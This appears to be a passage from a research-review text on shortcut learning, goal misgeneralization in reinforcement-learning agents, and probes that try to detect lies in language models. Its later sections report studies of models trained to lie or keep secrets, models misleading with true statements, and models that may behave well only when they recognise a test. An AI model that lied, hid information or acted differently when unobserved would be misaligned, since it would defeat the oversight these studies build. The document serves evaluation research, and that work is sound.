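Let x be the feature labeled causal, r the non-causal features, and s the strength of the link between r and y. The model trained with s = 1. Using all the features worked better when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but using only x worked better when s changed to −1.

Assume that r is independent of x and averages zero, and let V be the variance of b·r. Apart from the noise, the average squared error is (1 − s)²V for a model that uses all the features and s²V for one that uses x alone. These are equal at s = ½, so the model that uses all the features has the lower error until the unstable link has lost half its strength. This may explain why moderate differences between American states or hospitals don't favour causal features.

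The formula also shows that stability matters more here than causation, because r helps produce y there in the same way x does. The simulation would give the same results if r were a set of causes whose effects varied from place to place.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden confounders. If severity is missing from the records, a non-causal feature, such as a nurse's decision to check on a patient more often, may stand in for it. Leaving that feature out would remove the model's only information about severity. This explanation is consistent with the finding that extra features helped, but it doesn't identify the hidden variable in any of the 16 tasks.

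The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory that causal methods have the smallest worst-case error when features may change by any amount. They doubt that ordinary datasets meet the theory's assumptions, and ask its supporters for real benchmarks where causal methods outperform others.

One of their exceptions supports the view that a causal relation can vary. On a task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, the model's accuracy in the new domain rose when they removed the skill being tested, such as rounding, from its inputs. The skill affects whether a student gets the answer right, but rounding may be easy for students at one school and hard for those at another. A model that learned the pattern at the first school would then do worse at the second.

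In tests of shortcuts, the distinction between causal and non-causal features differs from the distinction between structure and surface features. For example, a model that recognises diabetes partly from high blood pressure is using a real sign of the disease. To call that sign a shortcut, the tester has to show that it becomes unreliable somewhere within the range of conditions the claim covers.

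### Checks before blaming the model

When a model does badly on varied inputs, testers can look for several other explanations before they conclude that it used a shortcut.

1. *Ask people for the answers again.* They should see the varied inputs without the originals, mixed with some unaltered ones. The forty people who classified the edited digits all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images, so their disagreements over the edited ones came from the edits and not from carelessness. Testers should drop inputs on which people can't agree, or score them separately.

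2. *Work out the best possible score.* Someone who expected a perfect reader of shapes to score 100% on Coloured MNIST, instead of 75%, would blame the model for errors in the key.

3. *See whether the name of the source helps.* Train one predictor on the features that supposedly fix the answer, and another on the same features plus the name of the source. If the second gives better probabilities on held-out data from the same sources, the relation between those features and the answer probably differs between sources. In Coloured MNIST, the name of the environment adds nothing for a predictor that sees only shape. The check needs sources with similar inputs, because otherwise there is nothing to compare.

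4. *Leave out each source in turn.* The spread of the results gives a rough idea of how much environments differ, and the worst result matters as much as the average. Li and colleagues also recommend choosing a model's settings this way, contrary to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. With three sources, though, this gives only three observations.

5. *Refit the last layer.* Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate several possible causes of failure by keeping a network's features fixed and changing only the classifier on top.

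The last check uses four error rates. Suppose a tumour classifier has these:

| Classifier on top of the fixed features | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Old hospitals | 5% |
| Refitted on the new hospital | New hospital | 8% |
| Refitted on all the hospitals together | New hospital | 10% |
| The original | New hospital | 30% |

Here the features contain nearly all the information needed, since a single classifier could get 90% of the new cases right. The other 20 points of error come from how the original classifier weighted those features, as in Waterbirds, where the network gave too much weight to the background. If the second figure were 28%, the features would lack much of the information needed at the new hospital.

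Galstyan and colleagues found that the main source of error varied with the dataset, the method and the length of training. On the tumour images, making the features more similar across hospitals left them less useful at hospitals not seen in training. On Coloured MNIST, most methods achieved invariance only in the training environments.

A different pattern would cast doubt on the labels. If the second figure were 8% but the third were 28%, the features would support an accurate classifier at each hospital, but no single classifier would work at all of them. The network may have arranged its features differently for different hospitals, or the hospitals may label the same tissue differently. The tester can check for labeling differences by asking pathologists from each hospital to label the same slides.

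## Whether goals and honesty carry over to new situations

The programmer of a video game decides what earns points, whereas pathologists can disagree about a label. Games are therefore a good way to test whether a system that acts, rather than answers questions, has learned the right goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

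Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

The share of coins collected is a misleading score, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent did not seek out the coin and kept running past it.

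When the coin is always at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over the other. After Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the moved coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the position helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese. The agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

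"Run to the end" could mean moving right or going to the wall at the end. To separate the two, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, so it had learned to move right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference to them.

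Sometimes training does not determine which goal is correct. The researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Either colour or shape could have defined the target in training, so the test measures a preference, as with the cat in elephant skin.

To distinguish a wrong goal from no goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

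p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The sum for p_agent covers possible goals, R, and the sum for p_device covers fixed rules, d, that react to what the agent observes without pursuing a goal. Each goal or rule is weighted by its prior plausibility, η. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device. In a test on a small grid with paths generated by a program, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The sums are too large to compute for complex games, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on watching what the agent does.

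### Probes and negated sentences

For a model that writes text, a similar question is whether it reports what it internally registers as true. Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. Training a probe resembles refitting the last layer of an image classifier, because the network stays fixed. The researchers feed it statements labelled true or false, record the activations a, and often fit a formula of the form

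p(true) = σ(w·a + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The list of weights w is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on statements about several topics and tested them on a topic they had left out. The probes did well on the new topic, which suggested that they had found something general. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a model from Meta and also tested them on negated versions of the statements. The table gives the probes' accuracy at three layers of the network.

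| Test statements and training data | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, topic left out of training | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, training on ordinary statements from other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, training also on their ordinary versions and on negations from the other column's topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way. If it classified 82% of the original statements correctly, it would classify only about 18% of the negated ones correctly. The actual scores on negated statements lie between 18% and chance, so these probes had learned to track neither the truth of a statement nor its truth with the "not" removed.

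Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the original data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". More data would rule out only some of them. Training statements need labels that people can agree on, and such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to check. The discrimination premise is therefore hard to satisfy for disputed claims, where a probe would be most useful.

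Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a structure in the activations that explains the failure. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activations for a statement on topic i as

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ s t_P.

Here μ_i is the average for the topic, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses when the statement contains a negation. Among ordinary statements, true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on these will learn roughly that sum. Among negated statements they differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe separates those depends on

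(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If the two directions are equally long, the probe can't separate negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe does worse than chance, as most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a score below chance doesn't show that the model has lost the information, since the probe may have the labels reversed.

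Bürger and colleagues therefore trained on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, which let them estimate t_G separately. Their probe correctly classified 94% of statements on unseen topics. They then tested it on replies, some of them lies, that Meta's LLaMA3-8B gave in role-play. In one scenario, an estate agent answers a buyer's question about a house with hidden termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, the probe was right 93.8% of the time. Logistic regression trained on the same statements did just as well on the unseen topics but scored only 79% on the role-play replies.

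The role-play result has a weakness because a probe could have detected the incentive to lie in the prompt instead of the falsehood in the reply. Each scenario had one version with that incentive and one without, and most of the lies presumably came from the version with it.

### Looking for truth without labels

If labels cause the trouble, one could try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which uses only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. Then it looks for a probe p that minimises

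[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term makes the two probabilities sum to one. Without the second, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed at about 83%. That model's activations therefore still held information that its answers no longer reflected.

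Levinstein and Herrmann had less success with plain sentences and their negations. Their probes satisfied the condition almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The minimum is 50%, because the method doesn't determine which side is "true" and the score uses the better of the two possible labelings. Most of the probes had learned which sentence contained the negation, although subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this.

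Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the condition can't single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with h = 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible value even though its output depends only on the number of letters. With N questions there are 2^N such properties, and only one of them matches the correct answers.

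The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear formula can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt about a film review. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many runs, the probe predicted the added word perfectly.

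In another experiment, the prompt gave a character called Alice a randomly chosen opinion of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt also said that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers, so a model that continues the text sensibly should agree with her. That objection doesn't apply to the "Banana" experiment, so the conclusion that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent still stands. On ordinary review prompts, that feature was usually the right one.

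### Other kinds of lie

Studies from 2026 test probes on lies that differ more from the probes' training data. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen honest example above a randomly chosen dishonest one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and events in novels. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction.

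A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. The result is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but little evidence that the joint probe would catch an unfamiliar kind of lie, because it had trained on examples of both troublesome kinds. The model also may not use the general direction. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction made it slightly less confident.

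von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the surface features behind such failures. They had models answer factual questions as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the simplest comparison, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's prompt, so a probe can succeed by telling the prompts apart. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in all datasets that produce honesty and deception with different instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

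Another test puts truth and obedience in conflict. The model gets the question "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table shows the AUROC for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
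|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple statements and orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first four probes look equally good in the first column, but the last column suggests that all of them relied at least partly on whether the model was following instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data. The fifth probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. They designed its training data to break that link, so its perfect score against obedience is expected. Its 0.98 on the characters is more impressive because the probe was not trained on them.

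Even so, passing tests for known confounders doesn't guarantee that a probe will work in other cases. On another model, Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of these tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. It must have been responding to some other feature.

The known-answers premise also needs care, because a model playing a flat-earther is arguably acting rather than lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. They chose this definition because a false answer can mislead users whatever the reason.

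The problem is worse for models that researchers have trained to lie. A model trained to call the sky green may still represent it as blue, but it may also have changed its view or just learned to give that answer automatically. In *Did You Lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence in most of them that the model held the belief it was supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 new ones that reason openly about a secret, such as the user's gender, before denying it in the final answer.

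Three detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning had median accuracies of 81% to 85% when a prompt told ordinary models to lie, where guessing gives 50%. On the 13 models trained to keep a secret, two of these detectors fell to about chance and the third, the "Did you lie?" probe, fell to 65%. A fourth detector, which read the reasoning, scored 82% on the trained models, but the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the secret. The researchers also prompted models that had not been trained this way to keep the gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well on these models, so training must have caused its failure on the trained ones. The other two detectors failed on the prompted models too, so the unfamiliar kind of lie is enough to explain their failure.

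*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on much broader data, 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and reports that the probes detect sabotage effectively. Breadth should help because a surface feature is less likely to correlate with honesty in all 28 kinds. But about three quarters of the transcripts are existing data with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", so they may still share features that other settings lack.

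Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, an estate agent can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying "the last inspection found nothing" if the house got termites after that inspection.

### When the test is itself a cue

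All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. If it can recognise tests, the rules "be honest" and "be honest when this looks like a test" may produce the same answers in every test, just as two different rules earned the same reward in CoinRun.

Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see bad behaviour in only 1% of them. This tenfold difference would come entirely from the cues the model uses to recognise tests.

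*Evaluation awareness* is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes this ability from the harder-to-measure tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. It describes an earlier benchmark in which Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acts as an agent. The best models can therefore recognise tests well above chance when asked, but these scores don't measure how often they would consider the question unprompted.

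The scores also depend on incidental choices. *EvalDetectBench* found that the same questions don't work equally well for every model, and that scores vary with the model that wrote the transcripts. If one model wrote most of the tests and another wrote most of the ordinary conversations, a judge could succeed by recognising the writer.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, a linear probe on internal activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The limits of truth probes apply here too. Test prompts differ from ordinary ones in wording and layout, so a probe could separate them even if the model does not represent that it is being tested. The result shows that the information is available to the model, but it does not show that the model's behaviour depends on it.

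*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, on being tested during an information-retrieval task. The later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and often understood their precise purpose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now report on evaluation awareness, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that they use different metrics, some for what a model represents internally and others for what it says or does. Their figures therefore can't be combined to show a trend.

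Researchers could use an invariance pair to test directly whether a model's good behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. They would give the model the same task with and without those signs and compare how often it behaves well. A clear difference would show that its behaviour depends on them. If there is no difference, the model may be ignoring the signs, or it may have recognised both versions as tests from some other sign the researchers left in.
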